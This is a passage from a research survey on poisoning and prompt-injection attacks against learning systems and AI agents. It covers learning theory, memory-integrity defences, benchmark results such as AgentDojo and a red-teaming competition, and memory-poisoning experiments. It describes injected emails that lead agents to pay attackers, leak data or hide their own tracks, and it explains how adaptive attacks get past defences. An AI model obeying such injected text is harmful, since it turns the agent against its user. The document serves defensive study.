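Researchers studied this problem in spam filters and intrusion detectors long before language-model agents existed. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks in three ways. First, a causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in the trained system without changing what it learns. Second, an integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Third, attacks range from targeted, aimed at one particular case, to indiscriminate.

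Suppose the office agent has a screen that sorts invoices into genuine and fake, and retrains on the invoices it receives:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Feed the screen examples until it accepts an outsider's invoices | Feed it examples until it rejects so many honest invoices that the owner turns it off |
| Exploratory | Try different fakes until one gets past the screen as it stands | Look for honest invoices that the screen already rejects |

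Hijacking a system through its learning is usually a causative integrity attack, and often a targeted one. Testers who attack a frozen copy of the system will miss such attacks because the copy doesn't learn.

Barreno and colleagues warned that an adversary may be able to shape how an online learner (one that trains continuously) changes. They calculated the effort this takes against a simple anomaly detector, which classifies anything within a fixed distance of the average of its past data as normal. As a precaution, the detector retrains only on points it already classifies as normal. The attacker places points just inside the boundary, on the side facing the point they want accepted as normal. The average shifts towards these points and the boundary moves with it, so the attacker can place the next points further out.

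To move the centre by $D$ times the fixed distance over $T$ rounds of training, where $D$ is more than 1 and less than $T$, the attacker needs at least this many points:

$$\left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

For $D = 3$, that is 27 points over four rounds but only 10 over ten rounds. Frequent retraining therefore lets the attacker succeed with fewer points, although the attacker always needs at least 8.

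These numbers are so small because the attacker supplies all the data. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points, the attacker needs at least $N(e^D - 1)$ points, or about 19,000 when $N$ is 1,000 and $D$ is 3. A long honest history gives a lot of protection because the detector never discards old data. A learner that favours recent experience would get less protection from it.

The precaution fails because the detector compares new data with a standard that earlier poisoned data has shifted. An agent that accepts new memories if they fit its existing ones has the same weakness.

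### How much corrupted data a learner can tolerate

One might hope that honest data would outweigh a little poison. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out how little it has to be. In their model, a learner tries to find a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Each time it asks for an example, it gets an honest one with probability $1-\beta$ and one of the attacker's choice with probability $\beta$. If the learner must guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ in each class, then it needs

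$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 2%, the limit is $0.02/1.02$, or about 1.96%. An attacker reaches it by controlling about 196 of every 10,000 examples.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose one of two rare suppliers, Ashby and Birch, is honest and sends 2% of genuine invoices, while the other is a fraud and sends 2% of fakes. If Ashby is honest, the attacker adds Birch invoices marked genuine and Ashby invoices marked fake. At the limit, 10,000 examples marked genuine will include about 196 from Ashby and 196 from Birch, and the examples marked fake will show the same balance. If Birch is honest, the attacker does the reverse, and the learner receives the same data. Whichever supplier it accepts, it will misclassify 2% of genuine invoices in one of the two situations. More data won't help, because the proportions stay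 the same.

The result covers every learning algorithm, however much data or computing power it has. It requires only that the set of possible rules include two that disagree in the way the Ashby and Birch rules do. But it also assumes an attacker who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power, and it requires a guarantee that holds for every possible mix of cases. A real learner facing a weaker attacker may do better.

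Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes noise as benign when it affects all examples in the same way, for example when each label has the same chance of being wrong. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that learners can learn some useful types of rule despite any fixed rate of such mislabelling below one half. A company whose system copes with 5% random mistakes in its data therefore can't conclude that the system would withstand 5% poisoned data.

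Even below the limit, learning may be impractical. Kearns and Li show that when $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, or 0.5% in this example, a learner can succeed by choosing a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, though finding that rule may take too much computing. Closer to the limit, the learner needs much more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples must be at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the limit and $d$ measures the complexity of the set of rules. With $\varepsilon$ at 2% and $\Delta$ at 0.1 percentage points, the first term is 20,000. Halving the distance raises it to 80,000.

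### Why low average error doesn't rule out a hijack

The error rate in this theorem is an average over the cases the learner normally receives. A hijacker may want only one bad behaviour in one rare situation. If the outsider's invoices make up one in 10,000 of those the screen normally receives, the screen could accept every one and still be 99.99% accurate.

To rule out that behaviour through average error alone, the owner would need to guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.01%. The attacker's share of the examples would then have to stay below about one in 10,000. Even this might not be enough, because the theory assumes that future cases arrive in the same proportions as the honest training data. An attacker who has taught the screen to accept a certain kind of invoice can send more invoices of that kind.

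The theorem is about sorting cases into two classes, so its percentages don't transfer directly to a language model that saves free-text notes. The problem with relying on averages still applies, and it explains why regression tests like Cursor's might miss a single bad habit.

### Learning from a long series of tasks

Kearns and Li's learner produces one rule from one source of data. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a model that trains on one task after another. At each step it fits the new task while paying a penalty for moving away from its previous weights:

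$$w_t \in \arg\min_{w} \left\{ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t} \right\}$$

Here $L_t$ is the error on the current task and $H_t$ controls how strongly the model resists change in each direction. This is a concrete case of $U$, with the weights as the state. The defender chooses $H_t$ and the attacker chooses how to alter the data. Hu and Duan ask whether the model still converges on the right answer as tasks accumulate:

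| Tasks the attacker poisons | Changes to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Push it in a consistent direction | No guarantee of convergence |
| A constant share | Average out to zero, but with no limit on size | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed number, however long training lasts | Any size or direction | Converges if the system detects attacks and rolls back |
| A constant share | Average out to zero, with limited size | Converges, and a suitable choice of $H_t$ can speed this up |

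The case in the first row is the most worrying for a deployed agent, since an attacker who can send one email can usually keep sending them. No choice of $H_t$ guarantees convergence in this case, because the learner can't distinguish an attacker's steady influence from a real change in the world, such as a supplier's customers starting to pay into a new account.

The defence in the third row has to distinguish between two causes of a sudden jump in the weights: the latest task may be poisoned, or an honest task may be correcting the effects of an earlier poisoned one. Hu and Duan calculate a score from the last two updates that removes the influence of everything before them. If the score is too high, the system discards both updates. The remaining error is proportional to $K^2/T$ for $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, so twice as many attacks require four times as many tasks to reach the same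 accuracy.

In experiments with two image models, the researchers poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the score flagged all ten on both models. On one model, accuracy looked stable even without the defence, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed the attacks.

These results do not yet cover an agent that someone is trying to hijack. The convergence proof for rollback applies to linear models when the attacker alters only the labels, and the attacks are availability attacks, which aim to raise general error. The exact method also stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. For a language model with 7 billion weights, that is about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ numbers, so using the method at that size would require the less demanding approximations that the paper suggests.

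### Biba's rule and the slow loss of trust

Another approach is to ignore how much of the data is bad and track where it goes. Kenneth Biba did this for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, based on how much harm someone could do by tampering with it. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads something drops to the level of what it read, if that is lower than its own:

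$$\text{new level} = \min(\text{program's level},\ \text{data's level})$$

A program may change only data at or below its current level. Biba proved that under this rule, information can't move from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs pass it on. For the office agent, this would block the whole route from an email to a session summary, then to a skill, and then to a trusted setting.

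Biba admitted that the rule had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could lose access to data it needed by reading a less trusted file, and someone would have to restart it to restore its level. Restarting doesn't help a learner whose memory has lost its trusted level, because the next session begins by reading that memory.

Suppose the agent has one memory with one label, and 5% of sessions store something untrusted in it. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the memory is still clean after 50 of them is

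$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8%. The memory is more likely than not to have lost its trusted status after 14 sessions. "Clean" here means free of untrusted content, most of which would be harmless, but the label can't show which entries are harmful. From then on, an agent that follows the rule strictly can take no protected action after reading its memory.

Hu and colleagues apply the low-water-mark rule to agents in ClawMMU, a design they have not yet built. A summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs. They also count the model as an untrusted input, because injected text can steer whatever it writes. Every note the model writes therefore starts at the lowest authority level, even if the model read nothing suspicious in that session, and only the owner can raise that level. There are four ways to limit this loss of trust, and each has a drawback.

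### Not learning from untrusted data

The simplest defense is to keep untrusted data out of $U$. Barreno and colleagues recommended that, as an adversary gains more control over data, the learner ignore whatever might be tainted. The office agent could still learn from its user's instructions and corrections, but it could not learn that a supplier has changed its invoice format.

The agent's record of its own actions isn't automatically safe to learn from either. If the agent paid £90 because that was the amount on a stranger's invoice, the record contains a number the stranger chose. When a service learns from all its customers, each customer's feedback is also untrusted data for the others. Excluding that feedback would remove most of what the service was meant to learn from.

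Barreno and colleagues describe a milder version, in which designers build in more knowledge at the start so that new data has less influence. This reduces the influence of honest data as well as the attacker's.

### Keeping memories separate by source

The system can instead learn from everything but store what it learns from trusted and untrusted sources separately. A session that makes payments would start with only the trusted memory, while a session that answers questions about past emails could use both. A malicious note then lowers the trust level of only one part of the memory.

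*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can still make some use of the untrusted part by applying Willison's two-model pattern to memory searches.

Separation works poorly for lessons that draw on many sessions. If 5% of sessions contain untrusted content, a skill distilled from 30 sessions has a 21% chance of including none, so the most general skills are the least likely to qualify for the trusted store. Separation is also hard to apply to weights, which mix everything the model has trained on, so the operator would have to train a separate version for each level of trust.

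### Requiring endorsement

The system can also require endorsement of each item before the agent relies on it. Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of PerMIT, with the core of the proofs checked in Lean. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved exactly for that tool. And if two runs have the same starting conditions and user input, but different untrusted memories, then

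$$DT_1 = DT_2 \;\Rightarrow\; B_1 = B_2$$

where $DT$ is the full record of what the system displayed for approval and what the reviewer decided, and $B$ is the agent's behaviour. Hidden text in memory can affect the agent only by changing something in that record.

This makes the reviewer's decision the weak point. Endorsement slows the accumulation of risk but does not stop it. If a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of poisoned items, and the decisions are independent, an attacker who gets 50 poisoned items reviewed has a 64% chance of at least one approval.

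An approval can also allow more than the user expects. In PerMIT, an approval covers an exact value for a particular tool, with no limit on the date or purpose. Once the user has confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent may use it for a different payment next month, with any amount that the user has typed or approved for the same tool. ClawMMU would be stricter about standing permissions. A permission to pay the rent, for example, would apply only if no untrusted content had entered the context in which the agent proposed the payment.

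PerMIT can reduce the work of reviewing by sharing approvals, so that once enough users have endorsed an item, it becomes available to others without further checks. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of poison getting through falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include a limit on how many identities the attacker controls. That limit would be hard to enforce on a service where anyone can easily open accounts.

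### Keeping snapshots and rolling back

Finally, the operator can save copies of $M_t$ and return to an earlier one after discovering an attack, but this loses everything learned since. It is the only one of the four that repairs damage already done to the state. An operator who takes 40 sessions to notice an attack needs a copy at least 40 sessions old. Hu and Duan's method goes back only two updates, which is enough only if the poison's effects are noticed almost immediately.

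Labels can make recovery less wasteful by keeping memory that doesn't depend on a revoked source usable. In ClawMMU, each source has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes it, and every summary records the counters of the sources behind it. When the agent retrieves a summary, the software compares the recorded counters with the current ones and stops trusting the summary if it depends on a revoked source. The current counters are stored outside the snapshots, so restoring an old snapshot can't make a revoked note valid again. According to Hu and colleagues, both MemLineage and the design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) carry labels through memory but lack this kind of revocation.

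The method requires a complete record of each memory's sources. It also does not address actions the agent took before the owner revoked a source, which Hu and colleagues list as an open problem.

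## Experiments on hijacking within a single session

Theory can identify which attacks are possible, but measuring how often they succeed requires experiments on real models. Most of these experiments cover a single session, so they don't measure any later harm from what the agent might have learned.

### How a hijacking test works

Several of the CaMeL results come from the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and a company's Slack channels. Each simulation has a stored state, such as an inbox or an account balance, and tools that let an agent read and change it.

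Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task. In the bank, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The simulated data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the software puts the attacker's text into them. The agent starts with only the user's request and reads the attacker's text when a tool returns it. After the run, ordinary code checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

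The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same simulation gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

attack cases. The version that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes has more than 900.

AgentDojo scores utility and attack success separately, because an agent that refuses to do anything can't be hijacked but is useless. It measures utility both with and without attacks. In the 2024 tests, most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. One defence, a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool's output looked like an injection, raised so many false alarms that utility fell sharply even without attacks.

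A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed. On one travel task, the attacker wanted GPT-4o to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one but not the other, so the attack scored 0%. AgentDojo can test whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task when it is given as an ordinary request, which helps separate security from incompetence.

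The choice of tasks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In the most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model chose its tools before reading any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker's tasks required sending or changing something. In 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For an agent that pays invoices, this would be true most of the time.

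The researchers expected this defence to have another weakness. If a user gives the agent several tasks without clearing its context, an injection could tell it to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs. AgentDojo didn't test this.

### Attacks developed for one model

In the January 2025 study by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The model had been one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The figures are now out of date, but the method is still worth following.

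Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, developed the new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, then measured the results on other office tasks they had set aside. The increase therefore can't be due to attacks that work only on the tasks they were written for. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack simulations, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

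The average success rate on five injection tasks rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. The results for each task are more useful than the average for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which would let them launch many other attacks. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, but a single success would do serious damage.

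The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a revised version of AgentDojo that corrects errors in the tasks, removes some low-quality ones and adds a simulated computer terminal. AgentDojo scores from different years may therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

### A public competition

A competition can test more attack ideas than a few red-teamers can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes one held by Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, which were among the most capable available at the time.

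The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, an assistant was checking the user's inbox for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email was designed to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply to the user. Ordinary code checked what the agent had done, and a language model judged the reply.

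Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the main results, participants succeeded in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are hard to translate into a risk for a real product. Participants had unusual advantages, because they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the figures combine beginners with experts and count every practice attempt, even those never submitted for judging, so a skilled attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.5 could be well above 0.5%. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any extra filters, so the results measure the models alone.

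Coding agents were the hardest to hijack, with 2.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the more artificial scenarios make models look easier to hijack than they would be in practice.

#### Capability and robustness

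More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time even if the two were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

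Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are. The data fit this conclusion, but the competition couldn't separate the effects of training from other differences between companies.

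#### Attacks that transfer in one direction

After the competition, the researchers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern.

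A likely explanation is that simple tricks work on a weak model, while an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit something the models have in common. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Transfer may look stronger than it is, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and the sample included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5.

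Dziemian (2026) writes in a Gray Swan post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will likely crack everything. That is a bit overstated, since more than half of the attacks failed at the low end of the range. But a company that uses a weaker model has reason to worry about attacks developed against a stronger one. Testing a strong model with attacks that worked on a weak one also can't show that the strong model is safe.

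### Defences trained into the model

Developers try to make models refuse injected instructions in two main ways. The first is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by authority. The developer's rules usually rank highest, followed by the user's request, and text returned by a tool has no authority. Training presents the model with conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward all invoices, the model should write the summary without forwarding the invoices.

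The second is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to respond correctly to them. They then repeat the process on the improved model. People can supply the attacks, and Gray Swan gives AI companies competition data for this purpose but keeps some back for future tests. A model can also supply them, and OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

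Neither method gives the model a rule it can't break, and the training relies on attacks somebody has already thought of. Meta entered SecAlign-70B, a model built specifically to resist prompt injection, in the competition, and participants still hijacked it. Their successes rose sharply partway through, and Dziemian and colleagues think someone may have found an effective strategy then and reused it.

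The evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason at length before it acts makes it harder to hijack. Attacks from the competition succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. Anthropic found that reasoning in Claude Opus 4.8 cut successful attacks on coding agents from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts, but raised them on browser agents from 17.8% to 31.5%.

### Results from 2026 system cards

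AI companies publish system cards, which describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 2026, reports these results for the model with extended reasoning:

| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Model alone: successful attempts | Model alone: scenarios with a success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
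| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | No successes |

These are large improvements. For Opus 4.8, the success rates for the model alone were 7.03%, 7.14% and 31.5%. But no model in Anthropic's tests was the most robust at everything. Without extra safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5 at coding and browsing but less robust at operating a computer.

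The last column includes extra safeguards, so it measures a product rather than the model alone. For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Extra safeguards don't always help much. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5 and gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The original safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

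Anthropic also compared models from several companies on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while it tested the other companies' models as customers get them, possibly with safeguards on.

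OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, updated in August 2026, separate attacks by the user from attacks hidden in data. According to TechRepublic, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The indirect rates are therefore the ones to use when judging an agent that reads outside email.

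These results also put the three versions in the opposite order from Anthropic's comparison. Luna was slightly more robust than the other two in OpenAI's tests but by far the least robust in Anthropic's, where an attacker had a 43.9% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. A buyer who looked at only one of these sources could easily choose the wrong version. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) studies this problem by testing 13 models on two attack surfaces and judging the results the same way on both.

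### The effect of repeated attempts

The formula for poisoned memory entries, $1-(1-p)^N$, also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. Halving the success rate to 0.5% brings the figure down only to 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how much this matters. The figures for two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, respectively. The last column is calculated from the success rate on one attempt.

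| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Persistence helped the attacker every time, but by less than the formula predicts, because the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, as in CAISI's study. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. The attacker's success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, with 200 attempts on each.

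The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker can study failed attempts and improve the attack, as the red-teamers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target than a tester does, and that repeated attempts make attackers easier to detect. This helps against someone who sends the same office agent 200 emails, but it helps less against someone who puts one injection on a public web page, because every agent that reads the page is another attempt. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of being hijacked, the attacker can expect about 100 successes on average, whether or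 not the attempts are independent.

### Why a low score is not a guarantee

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported on the test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but attacks could still succeed in scenarios the test didn't include. If 2.3% of all possible scenarios had a working attack, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The scenarios also weren't a random sample of what criminals will try, so even the 2.3% upper limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

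An earlier result of zero successful attacks did not hold in later tests. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In Anthropic's later coding tests of Opus 4.8, a newer model, attacks succeeded between 7% and 17% of the time. Either the newer model was easier to hijack or the newer test was harder, and the published rates don't show which.

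Small details of an attack can change its success rate considerably. When Debenedetti and colleagues used the wrong name for the user in an injection, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 45.8% to 23.2%. A careless tester could have concluded that the model was more secure.

For these reasons, security researchers want defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a specific attack but isn't robust. For example, they doubted that repeating the user's request after every tool call would stop an attacker who knew about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as summarised by Dziemian and colleagues, found that adaptive attacks could easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

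Tests described as "adaptive" differ greatly in strength. In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker called Shade trained directly against the test scenarios. In the coding test, Shade had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so the coding figure could fail to reflect weaknesses that are new in Opus 5. The Gray Swan comparison used a fixed set of attacks, which will become a less useful test of future models as companies learn to block them.

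A fair comparison between two models needs the same scenarios, the same number of attempts and equal effort to attack each one. Under those conditions, experiments can show that one model resists the tested attacks better than another, or that a defence reduces their success. One confirmed success is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but no number of failed attempts can rule one out, because an attacker can write an injection in more ways than anyone could test.

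## Experiments on hijacking through memory and training

Researchers were attacking deployed learning systems long before language-model agents existed. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that retrains on its users' email. They gave it spam that also contained ordinary words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that it became useless. A narrower attack made the filter block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract.

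They also tested a defence that measured how each new message changed the filter's accuracy and rejected messages that made it worse. This stopped the broad attack but not the narrow one, because a message aimed at a single future email hardly affects accuracy on the rest.

### Following one malicious message through memory

AgentDojo's tests end when the session ends. To find out what happens in later sessions, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues joined AgentDojo's tasks in MemoryDojo into 155 series of sessions, called trajectories. Of these, 93 stay in one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack) and 62 mix all four. Half of the mixed trajectories start with a memory that already holds about 48 ordinary conversations. The longest trajectories have 60 sessions.

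The malicious text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, usually in the first session. It contains a request for an action that is easy to check, such as sending $10 to the attacker or recommending a certain hotel. The attacker does nothing more, so the attack can continue only through memory.

The benchmark measures each stage of this process:

- **Insertion** is the share of trajectories in which the memory contains the malicious text, or part of its meaning, after the session where the agent read it.
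- **Retrieval** is the share of later sessions in which the memory system gives the agent at least one such entry.
- **Persistence** means that the agent retrieves an entry written or changed in the original session.
- **Propagation** means that it retrieves a malicious entry written later, for example because the agent obeyed the text and then saved a record of doing so.
- **Later behaviour** has two measures: the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of trajectories in which this happens at least once.

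In the published results, the agent did what the attacker wanted only in sessions where it had retrieved the poison, so

$$\text{later tasks hijacked} = \text{share with retrieval} \times \text{share hijacked after retrieval}$$

With the memory system A-MEM, the agent retrieved the poison in 90% of later tasks and acted on it in 23% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks. A defender can therefore reduce that share by making the agent less likely to retrieve the poison or less likely to act on it once retrieved.

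The researchers tested a basic attack and one tuned to each memory system. The table lists the result for the basic attack first, then the tuned one. These results are for an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna on trajectories that stay in one domain.

| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks hijacked | Trajectories hijacked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
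| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always in view, plus searchable archives | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of whole sessions | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

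All five systems were susceptible, even to the basic attack. Four stored the malicious text almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts and discards the rest. Graphiti's advantage came from retrieval. In one banking session that the researchers inspected, it had stored the text in full but returned only short facts that left it out. A change in how Graphiti retrieves memories could therefore bring the text back.

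With Letta, the tuned attack worked in about half of the trajectories, but where it worked, it seems to have affected most of the later tasks. This is likely because anything malicious that enters Letta's core memory is in view during every task.

A test that covers only one session can miss much of this harm. Under the tuned attack, the agent with Graphiti obeyed the attack text in 4% of the sessions where it first read that text, but in 9% of later tasks. With Mem0, the figures were 10% and 21%. The basic attack succeeded more often at first than later, so a single-session test can either understate or overstate an attack's later success.

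A long history of ordinary conversations gave some protection, as it did for the anomaly detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed. When the memory already held the 48 or so conversations, the attack worked at least once in 45% of trajectories with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0, 13% with Graphiti and none with Letta. Most systems still stored the malicious text, but it competed with more entries when the agent searched its memory. Letta went from the highest share of hijacked tasks to none, so the benchmark doesn't support a fixed ranking of memory systems.

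The choice of model also affected the results. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the malicious text in 51% of first sessions with Graphiti. It later retrieved the text in 38% of tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%. The researchers changed the agent's model and the memory system's model together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

Every trajectory begins with the agent reading malicious text, so these percentages don't estimate how often real agents get hijacked. Most of the results come from Luna, the least robust version of GPT-5.6 in Anthropic's comparison, and a more robust model might do better.

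### Agents that remember more are easier to poison

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways malicious text gets into memory. The office agent might save a note because an email tells it to, or because its developer has given it a standing rule to save anything relevant. When a conversation gets too long, the software may condense it into a summary and save that. The agent may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, a model decides what to save, so an attacker doesn't need to tell it to save anything.

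The researchers compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. Both used the model GPT-OSS-120B and their default memory settings. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads memories only when it searches for them.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
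|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got malicious content into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Stored attacks that affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that succeeded at both stages | 5% | 43% |

The last row is calculated from the published results for each type of attack. The difference between OpenClaw and Hermes was largest when the attacker made false claims without an instruction to save them. OpenClaw stored 8% of these claims and Hermes stored 65%.

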